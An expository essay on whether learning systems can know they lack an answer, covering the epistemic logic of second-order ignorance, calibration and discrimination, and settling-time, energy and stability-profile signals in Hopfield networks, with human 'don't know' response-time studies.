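# Whether a learning system can know that it does not know an answer, and what its settling time reveals

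## What it means to know that one does not know

A person or a computer program can lack an answer with or without knowing that it is missing. Suppose someone asks a program for the capital of Australia, and then for the surname of the first headmistress of a small village school. The program replies "Canberra" and "Hargreaves". Its training data contained the first answer many times but never the second, so it made up a plausible English surname. Because it states both answers without hedging, the person asking cannot tell from the wording which one to trust.

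Philosophers have long written about ignorance of one's own ignorance. Psychologists study the same matter in people and animals as metacognition, or cognition about cognition, and machine-learning researchers want programs that can decline to answer. Does anything inside a program differ between knowing an answer and not knowing it? One possible difference is how long the program takes. Some neural networks compute by repeatedly applying the same update to their internal state until it stops changing, and such a network might take longer to stop when it has no answer to find.

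*Known ignorance* is not knowing an answer and knowing that one does not know it. Someone in a windowless room who wonders whether it is raining in London is usually in this state. *Second-order ignorance* is not knowing an answer and being unaware of that. If the program cannot tell its invention from its memory, "Hargreaves" is an example. Popular writing calls the two "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Some writers use "second-order ignorance" loosely for any knowledge about one's own ignorance, which blurs this distinction because it includes known ignorance.

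### Why nobody can catch themselves at it

Second-order ignorance has an odd property: nobody can know, of a particular proposition, that they are in it. The proof takes three lines in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Write Kp for "the person knows that p", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". One principle needed is that knowledge implies truth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) writes as Kp → p. The other is that whoever knows two things together knows each of them. Now suppose that a person does know of their second-order ignorance about p:

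1. K(¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp). This is the supposition.
2. K¬Kp, because the person knows each half of what they know.
3. ¬K¬Kp, because what they know is true, and this is its second half.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition is false. A person can be in this state but cannot know at the time that they are in it. The argument is a special case of a result that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963: nobody can know both that something is true and that they do not know it.

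The philosopher Kit Fine gave the subject its fullest treatment in *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017), using slightly different terms from those above. He defines ignorance *whether* p as knowing neither p nor its negation. A person who is ignorant whether p, and does not know that they are, has what he calls Rumsfeld ignorance. This is second-order ignorance as defined here, applied to a yes-or-no question, and the three-line proof also applies to it. Fine reserves the term "second-order ignorance" for being ignorant whether one is ignorant whether p.

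His main theorem is that this state, too, is unknowable, but the proof needs a stronger logic, S4. Besides the principle that whatever is known is true, S4 assumes positive introspection, the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it. In S4, Fine's second-order ignorance and Rumsfeld ignorance always occur together, so second-order ignorance is unknowable because Rumsfeld ignorance is. In the weaker system T, which drops positive introspection, second-order ignorance can occur without Rumsfeld ignorance. For example, a student may have learned the date of a battle but be unable to tell whether she is remembering it or guessing. She knows the date but does not know that she knows it. By Fine's definition she has second-order ignorance, although she is not ignorant of the date, and she can know that she is in this position. Fine proves that in T every order of ignorance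 can be known in this way.

How much the theorem shows therefore depends on whether positive introspection holds, which philosophers dispute. The textbook *Logic 2* sets out a common argument against it. Suppose that knowing p requires that one could not easily have been wrong, so p must hold in every situation similar to the actual one. Knowing that one knows p then requires p to hold in every situation similar to *those*. Some of these may not be similar to the actual situation, so a person can meet the first requirement but not the second. This dispute does not affect the three-line proof.

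Fine shows that if positive introspection holds, then for any question a person is either not ignorant, ignorant and aware of it, or ignorant at every order, a condition he compares to a black hole. In S4, nobody can even know that they have second-order ignorance about at least one item on a finite list, let alone know which item. Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, proves that Rumsfeld ignorance can be defined in terms of plain ignorance, which makes several of the links between the two logically trivial, though still true.

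Recognising second-order ignorance requires a change of standpoint. According to i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* (2019), one person can coherently say that another does not know that they do not know X, but speakers who say this about themselves attribute to themselves a belief that they also hold to be false. A person can also recognise later that they were in this state. An engineer can test a program from outside. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses divergence between paraphrases to sort questions into known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns for a language model. If the program could use such a test itself, it would move from second-order ignorance to known ignorance, as its designers want, so it would still never know that it is currently in second-order ignorance.

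### Negative introspection and false belief

According to the axiom of negative introspection, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, a person who does not know p knows that they do not know it. If this were true of knowers, second-order ignorance would not exist. A perfect library catalogue comes close to this ideal, since a title missing from it proves that the library does not hold the book. Adding the axiom to the system S4 gives the system S5.

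False belief undermines the axiom of negative introspection, which says that anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. *Logic 2* describes a person with misleading evidence who believes something false and believes that they know it. They do not know it, because it is false, but they also do not know that they do not know it, because they think they do. *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* presents a tighter version of this argument, due to the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen. It assumes that people believe whatever they know, that anyone certain of something is also certain that they know it, and that nobody believes both a statement and its negation. Suppose a person is certain of p, but p is false. They are then certain that they know p. Since p is false, they do not know it, and by negative introspection they know that they do not. They therefore also believe that they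 do not know p, which contradicts their belief that they do. Anyone who accepts the axiom along with the other assumptions must conclude that no consistent person is ever certain of anything false.

San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, reports that philosophers almost unanimously reject negative introspection, including most who defend positive introspection. A natural fallback is the weaker claim that a person who does not know p *could* know that they do not. San shows that this claim and the matching weak form of positive introspection (whoever knows p could know that they know it) together entail both principles at full strength, including negative introspection, which false belief refutes.

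So a system that does not know an answer is not guaranteed, in general, to know that it does not know. A given system might still come close to negative introspection on some range of questions. Whether it does is an empirical question and depends on what happens inside the system.

### Signal, access and report

That empirical question has three parts. Does the system's state or behaviour carry a *signal* of ignorance, meaning any measurable property that differs between answers it knows and answers it does not? Does the system have *access* to the signal, meaning that some process inside it can read and act on it? Does the system's *report*, such as a stated confidence or the words "I don't know", depend on the signal?

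An overheating car engine illustrates the difference between a signal, access to it, and a report. The engine's heat is a signal even if nothing in the car responds to it. A sensor that cuts the fuel supply when the engine overheats gives the car access to that signal. A warning light on the dashboard is a report, even if it is faulty and comes on every hundred kilometres regardless of the temperature.

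The first two questions are often distinguished as knowledge *in* a network and knowledge *for* the network. If an engineer measures some quantity inside a network and finds that it predicts errors, there is knowledge in the network. It becomes knowledge for the network only when the network's own later processing uses it. Cleeremans (2015) draws a similar distinction in psychology. He identifies unconscious processing by behaviour that is influenced by knowledge the agent is unaware of, and proposes that conscious cognition depends on the system learning to redescribe its own activity. The distinction can be used without accepting his proposal about consciousness.

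Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, consider a population of neurons in the visual cortex whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the population indicates how closely the neurons agree, and so carries information about how reliable the estimate is. They count this information as metacognitive only if the brain uses it, for instance to give an unreliable estimate less influence. They distinguish a further step, in which the brain puts such information into a form people can share with each other. Their examples of usable cues include how long a process takes.

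A system that has access to information about its own performance may not report it. Shea and colleagues cite experiments in which people slowed down after errors that they did not know they had made. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes a study in which three-and-a-half-year-olds learned pairs of animals and objects, took a memory test, and then rated their confidence on a scale of smiling faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

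Reports can also go right for the wrong reason. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, point out that a person's confidence in a visual judgement might rest on information about the stimulus, without any representation of the judgement itself. A program could likewise learn to express doubt whenever a question mentions a small village. Its doubts would often be apt, and would owe nothing to its own state. (Researchers have proposed criteria for separating such reports from introspective ones, and have built second-order networks that take a first network's activity as input, to supply access where it is missing.)

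Some researchers would object that none of this counts as *knowing* that one does not know. They define metacognition as knowing what one knows, which they say requires a concept of knowledge that a network merely reacting to its own delays lacks. Proust rejects this definition because it settles by definition a question that experiments should decide. She describes a "procedural" metacognition in which animals and young children monitor their own cognitive activity through cues such as how soon it starts and how long it lasts, without representing their mental states as mental states. The procedural sense is the workable one for networks. A network that reliably withholds an answer because a signal in its own state marks the answer as missing knows in this sense that it does not know, whether or not it also meets the stricter definition.

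### Networks that settle

An *iterative network* applies the same update to its state repeatedly before giving an answer. The state is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, but one number is enough to show how the process works. For example, the update might replace x with tanh(2x), where the function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. Starting from x = 0.5, the successive states are 0.762, 0.909, 0.949 and 0.956, and the steps shrink as the state approaches a value near 0.957.

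That value is a *fixed point*, a state that the update leaves unchanged. It is also an *attractor*, because nearby states move towards it under repeated updates. This small system has a second attractor at −0.957 and a third fixed point at 0, which is not an attractor because nearby states move away from it. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting states that end there. Here all positive numbers form one basin and all negative numbers form the other. In larger systems an attractor can also be a bounded set of states through which the network keeps moving.

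The *residual* is the size of the change that one more update would make to the state, and the *settling time* is the number of updates until the residual falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the run from 0.5 settles after three updates. A run from 0.02 ends at the same attractor but takes eight, because it starts close to the border between the basins, where each update moves the state only slightly. If the two attractors stand for two possible answers and the starting state stands for the evidence, the slow run started from evidence that barely favoured either answer. This is the simplest reason to expect that settling time can signal ignorance.

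The same toy network also shows how the signal can fail. Suppose the right answer is the positive one, and a misleading input starts the network at −0.5. It settles on the wrong answer in three updates, as fast as it settles on the right one from 0.5. A *spurious attractor* is an attractor that corresponds to no stored memory or to a wrong answer, and it cannot be detected from settling speed alone. A subtler failure occurs near 0. A network that starts at 0.005 has a residual of only 0.005, which is below the threshold, so by the definition it has already settled, even though it would reach 0.957 if left to run. A small residual means that the state is hardly moving at that moment, but it may still be far from where it will end up.

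### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A system can be unsure of an answer for two distinct reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the data or chance in the world, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and learning can reduce it. For example, a sensible forecaster would give heads a probability of one half both for a coin that has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses and for a possibly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. That probability does not show that the forecaster has almost nothing left to learn about the first coin but a great deal to learn about the second.

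The position paper *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that a model can truly know when it does not know only if it represents this kind of difference through "second-order uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. (This differs from "second-order ignorance", because a forecaster who is unsure how far a coin is bent knows that she does not know.) Epistemic uncertainty matters most for an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike those the system was trained on. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs has learned nothing about X-ray images, and may still label one "dog" with high confidence.

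Settling time alone does not distinguish the two sources. A blurred photograph of a cat and a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal could both leave a network near the border between two basins.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge a signal or a report by comparing it with which answers turn out right and wrong. They can do this in two ways, and a system may pass one test and fail the other. One is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, for which zero is a perfect score. To calculate it, one groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share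 of all answers.

*Discrimination* is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose two systems each answer 60 of the same 100 questions correctly. System A attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. This matches its success rate, so its calibration error is 0. But every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. System B attaches 95% to its 60 right answers and 70% to its 40 wrong ones. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1.0. But System B is poorly calibrated. It is underconfident by 0.05 on its right answers and overconfident by 0.70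 on its wrong ones, for a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.31.

System B has a signal of its own ignorance, even though its confidence percentages are inaccurate. Withholding every answer below 80% confidence would remove all 40 of its errors and none of its correct answers, and anyone with a set of marked answers could correct the percentages afterwards. System A's confidence matches its overall accuracy but contains no information about which answers are wrong, so no rule based on confidence can separate its errors from its correct answers. Settling time is a count of updates, not a probability, so its calibration error can't be measured until someone converts it into a confidence. Its AUROC can be computed directly by giving faster settling a higher score.

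## Settling time in associative memories

An associative memory recovers a whole stored item from a part or a damaged copy of it, as a person may recover a tune from its first few notes. The simplest iterative network that does this is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It is useful for testing settling time as a signal of ignorance because the researcher chooses which items to store and can check whether the network has settled on one of them.

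### How a Hopfield network recalls a pattern

The network consists of N units, each of which has the value +1 or −1 at any moment. A pattern is a list of N such values, for example a black-and-white picture with +1 for each black pixel and −1 for each white one. Every pair of units has a connection with a weight, and the weights hold the memories. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, give the usual rule for setting them:

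J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_μi ξ_μj

Here J_ij is the weight between units i and j, ξ_μi is the value of unit i in pattern μ, and the sum runs over all stored patterns. Each pattern in which two units have the same value raises the weight between them by 1/N, and each pattern in which they differ lowers it by 1/N. The rule is a version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

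To recall a pattern, one sets the units to a damaged copy of it and then updates them one at a time in random order. The chosen unit i receives the input h_i = Σ_j J_ij x_j, the sum of the other units' current values, each multiplied by its weight. The unit becomes +1 if this input is positive and −1 if it is negative. The network has settled when no update would change any unit.

McCallum (2007), in *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, stores three patterns in a network of 16 units, which is small enough to follow by hand. The units form eight pairs, and both units in a pair have the same value in every pattern. The last row below is an unstored state in which each pair has the value it takes in at least two of the three patterns.

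| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Mixture | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |

Units in pairs 1 and 8 differ in all three patterns, so the weight between them is −3/16. Units in pairs 1 and 2 agree in A and B but differ in C, so the weight between them is +1/16. Suppose the network starts from pattern A with both units of pair 1 flipped to −1. The first of the two to update has an input of +0.44, so it returns to +1. The other then has an input of +0.81 and also returns to +1. No other unit changes, and the network has recalled A.

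Hopfield showed that this process must always come to a stop. He defined a quantity called the energy,

E = −½ Σ_ij J_ij x_i x_j

In this sum, the terms that depend on the value of unit i add up to −x_i h_i. A unit flips only when its value and its input have opposite signs, so these terms equal +|h_i| before the flip and −|h_i| after it. Each flip therefore lowers the energy by 2|h_i|. In the example, the energy falls from −5.5 to −6.4 and then to −8. Since the network has finitely many states and every flip lowers its energy, it must eventually reach a state where no unit can flip. These resting states are the network's attractors, each with its own basin. The proof assumes that the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i.

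### Capacity and spurious attractors

The *overlap* m_μ between the current state and pattern μ is the share of units that agree minus the share that differ. It is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for an unrelated state and −1 for a state in which every unit differs. Apart from a small correction, the input to a unit is the sum of its values in the stored patterns, each weighted by the overlap with that pattern: h_i ≈ Σ_μ ξ_μi m_μ. If the network is close to one pattern and unrelated to the rest, that pattern dominates the sum and the network moves towards it.

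Random patterns, however, always overlap slightly, and these overlaps act as noise that grows with the number of patterns. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, puts the limit at about 0.14 patterns per unit. A figure of 0.138 is also common, which gives about 138 random patterns for a network of 1,000 units. Just below the limit, up to about 3% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong, but just above it the share jumps to one half, which is no better than guessing. Recall of every pattern without any errors is guaranteed only up to N/(4 ln N) patterns in a network of N units, or 36 patterns for 1,000 units.

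Spurious attractors appear long before the network is full. The mixture in the table, which is one of them, agrees with each stored pattern in six of the eight pairs. Its overlap with each is therefore 0.5, and the input to each unit is roughly half the sum of the unit's values in A, B and C. The sign of that sum is the majority value, which the unit already has, so no unit changes. McCallum found that with three stored patterns there are always exactly four such states, counting a state and its negative image as one, whether the network has 16 units or 10,000. They correspond to the different ways of adding and subtracting the three patterns.

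If a new network learns three of these four mixtures instead of A, B and C, the original patterns are among its spurious attractors. An attractor therefore cannot be identified as genuine or spurious from the state alone. Any signal has to come from the relation between the state and the weights.

As the number of stored patterns rises, mixtures of more patterns appear. Near capacity, most spurious attractors look like random configurations with only a slight bias towards the memories. McCallum estimates that a moderately loaded network has thousands of spurious attractors for every stable memory. So the network nearly always gives some answer, and settling is very weak evidence that the answer is a memory.

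### What settling time measures

Consider first an iterative network whose state can take any value, and suppose that near an attractor each update multiplies the remaining distance by a factor r between 0 and 1. The residual then shrinks by the same factor, and after n updates it is rⁿ times its original size. Reducing it a thousandfold requires rⁿ = 0.001, so

n = ln(0.001) / ln(r)

For r = 0.5 this is about 10 updates, and for r = 0.95 it is about 135. A starting residual ten times as large adds about 3 updates when r = 0.5 and about 45 when r = 0.95.

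Settling time therefore depends on how strongly the attractor pulls in nearby states and how far the state has to move. The formula does not include whether the attractor is the right answer. Settling time can signal ignorance only if wrong answers tend to have weaker pull or lie further from the starting state, which varies from one network to another.

When a network contracts slowly, a small residual is also weaker evidence that the state is near its attractor. If each step multiplies the remaining distance by r, the next step covers a fraction 1 − r of that distance. With a stopping threshold of 0.01 on the step size, a network with r = 0.5 stops within 0.02 of its attractor, but one with r = 0.95 may stop while still 0.2 away.

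Each unit in a Hopfield network is either +1 or −1, so the natural measure of distance from a stored pattern is the number of wrong units. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, analysed a version that updates all its units at once. They proved that, close enough to a stored pattern and with few enough patterns in the network, each update at least halves the number of wrong units. Halving removes all the errors in five updates if 24 of 1,000 units are wrong at the start, and in fifteen if 24,000 of a million are wrong, so settling time grows with the logarithm of the network's size. They also showed that once errors are rare, each update roughly squares the fraction of wrong units, so the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the network's size.

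Settling time reflects the distance travelled even more plainly when units update one at a time. Ruppin and Yeshurun, in *An Attractor Neural Network Model of Recall and Recognition*, treat recall from a nearby starting point as a wait for the random update order to reach the wrong units. If d of n units are wrong and recall counts as complete once at most θ are, the expected wait is about n ln(d/θ) updates. For 500 units, with 20 wrong at the start and 10 allowed at the end, the formula gives 347 single-unit updates. Their simulations took between 300 and 400 on average.

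### Fast success and slow failure

The idea of using this as a test of recall is as old as the network. McCallum credits Hopfield's 1982 paper with the suggestion that the rate at which units change could identify spurious states. The reasoning was that a state inside a memory's basin goes straight down, while one that ends in a spurious attractor first follows a long, wandering path. Ruppin and Yeshurun built the idea into a model of human memory: the network recognises an item if it settles within a fixed time limit. They argued that spurious attractors have higher energy and much shallower basins than memories, so that settling into one takes considerably longer. (Whether people judge familiarity in some such way is a question for experiments on people.)

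Tanaka and Yamada stated the claim most clearly in *The Characteristics of the Convergence Time of Associative Neural Networks* (1993). They studied a layered network and one whose units feed back to each other, using equations for each network's overall state rather than for each unit. Both networks converge very fast to a memory when recall succeeds, in a time of order log N. When recall fails, they converge very slowly to a spurious state or do not converge. Simulations with 1,000 units showed the same pattern.

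Tanaka and Yamada proposed using this difference in settling time to tell successful recall from failure. Anyone running the network has to count the updates anyway, so the test needs no additional procedure. It can also save computing time, because a run that has lasted much longer than a successful recall would is not worth continuing. If the difference held for every input, settling time would be a nearly ideal signal that a Hopfield network does not know the answer.

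In McCallum's simulations, the length of the path to rest did not separate memories from spurious attractors. He stored five patterns, and then fourteen, in networks of 100 units and started them from 2,000 random states. One might expect this result with fourteen patterns, which put the network at its capacity, but it also held with five, which were below capacity.

The two results differ in where the network starts. Recall normally starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, so a successful attempt has only a short way to go. McCallum's random states were not especially close to any attractor, and those that ended on a memory first had to reach its basin. Reaching a basin probably takes up most of the settling time in that case, whether the network ends on a memory or a spurious state. An experiment that McCallum cites, by Horas and Bea (2002), fits this reading. They started their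 network near stored patterns, and it settled faster on memories than on spurious states. However, they had first applied a procedure that weakens spurious attractors, and their network stored its patterns as repeating cycles.

Settling time also depends on how many memories the network stores. Ruppin and Yeshurun gave the same inputs to a network of 500 units that held between 10 and 60 memories. Successful recall took longer as the number rose, although the memories remained stable. A time limit that suits a network with few memories would therefore reject genuine memories in a fuller one, so whoever sets the limit needs to know how many the network holds.

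### A mixture that settles at once

A Hopfield network, like the one-number network described earlier, can settle on a wrong answer as fast as on a right one. When the 16-unit network starts on the mixture in the table, every unit already agrees with its input, so the residual and the settling time are both zero. Judged by speed, this would be a perfect recall, even though the mixture is not one of the stored patterns.

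The test can fail even if no real input lands exactly on a mixture, because landing near one is enough. In a large network that stores three random patterns, flipping a random tenth of the units in the mixture lowers its overlap with each pattern from 0.5 to 0.4. The three overlaps are still almost equal, so the input to every unit still has the sign of the majority, and updating all the units at once restores the whole mixture in one step. Flipping a random tenth of the units in pattern A lowers the overlap with A from 1 to 0.8 and leaves the other two near 0. One update restores A as well, so the two settling times are identical.

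A blurred composite of three stored faces, for example, would resemble each of them about equally, and the network would settle quickly on a fourth face that it never learnt. Settling time would therefore give no sign of the network's ignorance in a case where such a sign would be most useful.

Komlos and Paturi proved that the number of such attractors grows exponentially with the number of stored patterns, and that their convergence properties are similar to those of the memories. This need not contradict Tanaka and Yamada, since a damaged copy that fails to lead back to its memory may well start far from any attractor. But it means that Tanaka and Yamada's test measures how close the input was to an attractor, which may not be a stored memory. This closeness is a fair guide to successful recall for damaged copies of known items in a network that is not too full, but not for arbitrary inputs.

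### Networks with asymmetric connections

The mixture settles because the energy must fall until it reaches a minimum, but that argument holds only if the weights between units are equal in both directions. Without this symmetry, a network may never settle. An example is a network of two units in which the first copies the second's value and the second takes the opposite of the first's. If they update in turn, starting with the second, the network goes from (+, +) to (+, −), (−, −), (−, +) and back to (+, +), and this cycle repeats forever.

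In 1986 physicists began to ask whether this apparent defect could help a memory. Parisi (1986), in *Asymmetric neural networks and the process of learning*, found that strong asymmetry may be crucial for learning. Hertz, Grinstein and Solla (1986), in *Memory Networks with Asymmetric Bonds*, examined networks with graded values and random noise. Asymmetry did little harm to the memories, though they tolerated somewhat less noise. But the many random-looking spurious states of a heavily loaded network became unstable. Hertz and his colleagues concluded that this improves retrieval, because the network has fewer wrong states to settle into.

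Sompolinsky's review, two years later, explicitly states the consequence for known ignorance. If spurious states are unstable and memories are stable, the activity of a network that fails to find a memory keeps fluctuating. An outside observer can therefore tell a failed recall from a successful one by checking whether the activity has settled, rather than by how long it takes to settle.

He requires the asymmetry to come from a learning procedure that makes the disturbance vanish close to a memory and persist elsewhere. Asymmetry added at random, for instance by cutting connections in one direction only, disturbs the memories as well. Large networks of two-valued units with random asymmetry move chaotically wherever they start. They may have some stable states, but the time needed to reach one grows exponentially with the size of the network. If the random part is weak enough, the state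 stays in a small region around a memory and averaging over time can recover the pattern, so movement alone does not show that recall has failed.

Zhao (2004), in *Designing asymmetric neural networks with associative memory*, built networks of 1,000 units in which a designer can adjust this behaviour. All the weights were +1 or −1, and a search procedure flipped them one by one until every unit in every stored pattern received an input of at least strength c in the right direction. As c increased, the basins of attraction widened, the weights became more symmetric, and the networks passed through three regimes.

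Below c = 28, almost no random starting state reached a memory. The network still stored the memories, but their basins were small. At c = 20, for example, the design guarantees that the network corrects up to about ten wrong units in one step, while a state unlike any memory wanders chaotically forever. Zhao suggested using such networks for "sensitive recognition". They come closest to what Sompolinsky described, since they settle if the input closely resembles a memory and otherwise keep changing state.

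At moderate values of c, the spurious attractors disappeared and almost every random state ended on a memory. Zhao preferred this regime for storage and retrieval, and it is a great improvement on the Hebb rule, under which fewer than 10% of random states reached a memory when the network held 50 patterns. But it is worse than the chaotic regime at detecting ignorance. When given pure noise, the network settles on a stored pattern, just as it does for a genuine cue, so its final state doesn't show that the input was unfamiliar. At still higher values of c, unwanted attractors returned as repeating cycles.

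A designer of such a network has to choose between wide basins, which let it recall from poor cues, and empty space between the basins, where the state can wander and so show that an input matches nothing.

### Energy as a rival signal

A symmetric network always settles, so one can examine its resting state instead of its settling time. Energy is the obvious measure to try, because learning a pattern lowers that pattern's energy. In terms of the overlaps m_μ, the energy is E = −(N/2) Σ_μ m_μ². In the 16-unit network, pattern A has an energy of −8, while the mixture, with three overlaps of 0.5, has an energy of −6. Energy therefore differs by a quarter between these two states, which settling time could not separate.

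This works when the network stores few patterns. When McCallum stored five patterns in a network of 100 units, the random starts led to 93 spurious attractors, and a single cut-off separated all five memories from all 93. With fourteen patterns, twelve were still stable, but most of the spurious attractors had lower energy than the memories, so no cut-off could separate the two.

Some researchers have reported better results for energy in fuller networks, which McCallum attributes to what they compare. The neuroscientist Rafal Bogacz used energy to tell learnt patterns from random ones that the network had not yet processed. Almost all random patterns have high energy, so the method rarely errs. The exceptions are the spurious attractors, which are a tiny fraction of all possible states but a large share of the states in which a network settles. A signal that distinguishes inputs very well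 can therefore still be poor at telling correct answers from spurious ones.

### The stability profile

Total energy is the sum of contributions from all the units, and their distribution holds more information than the sum. Unit i contributes −x_i h_i, and the more negative this value is, the more firmly the rest of the network keeps the unit in its current state. Robins and McCallum (2004), in *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors*, sorted these contributions by size into what they call an energy profile, and found that memories and spurious attractors have profiles of different shapes.

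The three-pattern network shows why. In a stored pattern, every unit has a contribution of about −1, so the profile is flat. In the mixture, the quarter of the units on which all three patterns agree have −1.5, and the rest, on which one pattern differs from the other two, have only −0.5, so some units are very stable and others barely stable. Learning pushes every unit of a stored pattern towards stability, whereas a spurious attractor has only whatever support the patterns happen to give it.

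The *stability ratio* summarizes the profile as a single number. It is the sum of the contributions of the least stable tenth of the units, divided by the sum for the most stable tenth. The ratio is near 1 for a flat profile and near 0 for a steep one. The next table shows all three signals for a large network that holds three random patterns. The table includes the negative image of pattern A, in which every unit has the opposite value.

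| State | Updates to undo 10% random damage | Energy | Stability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 1 | −N/2 | 1 |
| Mixture of A, B and C | 1 | −3N/8 | 1/3 |
| Negative image of A | 1 | −N/2 | 1 |

None of the three signals distinguishes a pattern from its negative image. Reversing every unit also reverses every input, so the energy, the profile and the path to rest all stay the same. Researchers usually avoid the problem by counting the two as one memory. But nobody stored the negative, and these signals cannot distinguish a network that returns it from one that answers correctly.

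The ratio remains more reliable than total energy as the network stores more patterns. In McCallum's run with fourteen patterns, every memory that was still stable had a ratio above 0.2, and only one spurious attractor did. But the right threshold depends on the load. With only four patterns stored, about half of the states above 0.2 were spurious, and a higher threshold would have been better.

Results were steadier when McCallum added noise during training and replaced the Hebb rule with one that changes weights only where a unit's output is wrong. Across 100 repetitions, a threshold of 0.2 found about 84% of the stable memories, and about 98 to 99% of the states it classed as memories were memories. A threshold of 0.25 was correct for nearly all the states it classed as memories, but it found only about 70% of the memories. Both thresholds did far better than settling time did anywhere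 in the same thesis.

A threshold is of little use if it has to be reset for each network. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025), in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, note that the 2004 threshold, which came from networks of only 32 units, varied between trials and between networks. They trained simple classifiers on the whole sorted profile and tested them on networks not used in training. In networks of 256 units with 10, 20 or 30 stored patterns, memories were easy to tell from spurious attractors when there were few patterns, but the two kinds of profile grew more alike as the number approached the capacity of about 35. A classifier with a single layer of weights generalized best across different numbers of stored patterns.

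Most of their work concerns a harder case, in which a network learns many noisy copies of each of a few originals. The copies overload the network, but the originals, or *prototypes*, can become attractors even though it was never trained on them. These attractors are technically spurious but are useful answers. In the standard test, the network learnt 100 copies of each of 20 prototypes, with a fifth of the units in each copy at risk of flipping. One typical classifier correctly labelled 95.6% of the prototypes, 99.2% of the other spurious attractors and 74.1% of the learnt copies, which were mostly unstable.

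Although the classifier's error rates were low, more than half of the settled states it labelled "prototype" were other spurious attractors, even without counting the unstable copies. The test data contained 3,000 prototypes and more than 438,000 other spurious attractors. The classifier labelled 2,869 of the prototypes correctly, but it also gave that label to 3,683 of the other attractors, which was under 1% of them. When wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, most of a signal's positive verdicts can be wrong even if it discriminates very well.

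McCallum also showed that a learning procedure can use the stability ratio. A Hopfield network that learns patterns one after another tends to lose the old ones. In a remedy called pseudorehearsal, a program starts the network from random states before each new pattern is learned, collects the states the network settles into, and trains it on these together with the new pattern. Many of the collected states are spurious, and the program has no list of the real memories to check them against. When the program used the ratio to decide which states to rehearse, the network could hold 0.3N patterns, significantly more than with earlier remedies.

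## How people tell that they do not know an answer

Most people asked for the middle name of the mayor of Ulaanbaatar will say "I don't know" at once, so they must have some signal of ignorance that arrives before a search has taken unusually long. A Hopfield network recalling a pattern from a damaged copy tends to settle quickly if it succeeds and slowly if it fails. People who relied on that difference alone would have to search for longer than a successful search usually takes before they could say "I don't know."

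### Fast and slow "don't know" answers

In 1976 the psychologists Kolers and Palef timed people as they said whether they had visited various cities. Participants were quickest to say that they had never visited Asian cities, slower for European cities and slowest for North American ones. People may search their memory longer when a place is familiar, or those who have never been to Asia may rule out every Asian city without searching for any of them.

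To control what participants knew, Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) taught them sentences such as "Bill has a rifle" and then asked whether related sentences were true, false or unknown. The right response to "Bill has a pencil" was "don't know", and participants gave such responses faster than they gave "true" or "false". They took longer to say "don't know" if they had explicitly learned that it was unknown whether Bill had a pencil than if they had learned nothing connecting Bill with pencils. Questions about general knowledge produced a similar pattern. People quickly said they did not know whether Ann Landers, an American advice columnist, had a law degree, but were slow to say so about a journalism degree.

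Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing that you don't know*, extended this work to stories. In some conditions, readers said "don't know" faster when the story never mentioned the matter than when it stated that the matter was unknown. The statement probably slowed them because it is itself a relevant memory, which takes time to examine.

Glucksberg and McCloskey explained these times with a two-stage account. A person first searches roughly for anything relevant, and if they find nothing, they say "don't know" at once. If they find something, they examine it in detail, and they say "don't know" more slowly if it does not yield an answer. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) takes this account as the starting point for a study of giving up. *Metacognitive perspectives on unawareness and uncertainty* (Egré and Bonnay, 2012) relates the two stages to two sources of ignorance: being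 unaware of what the answer might be, and being uncertain which possible answer is right. The fast response fits unawareness better, and the slow one fits uncertainty better.

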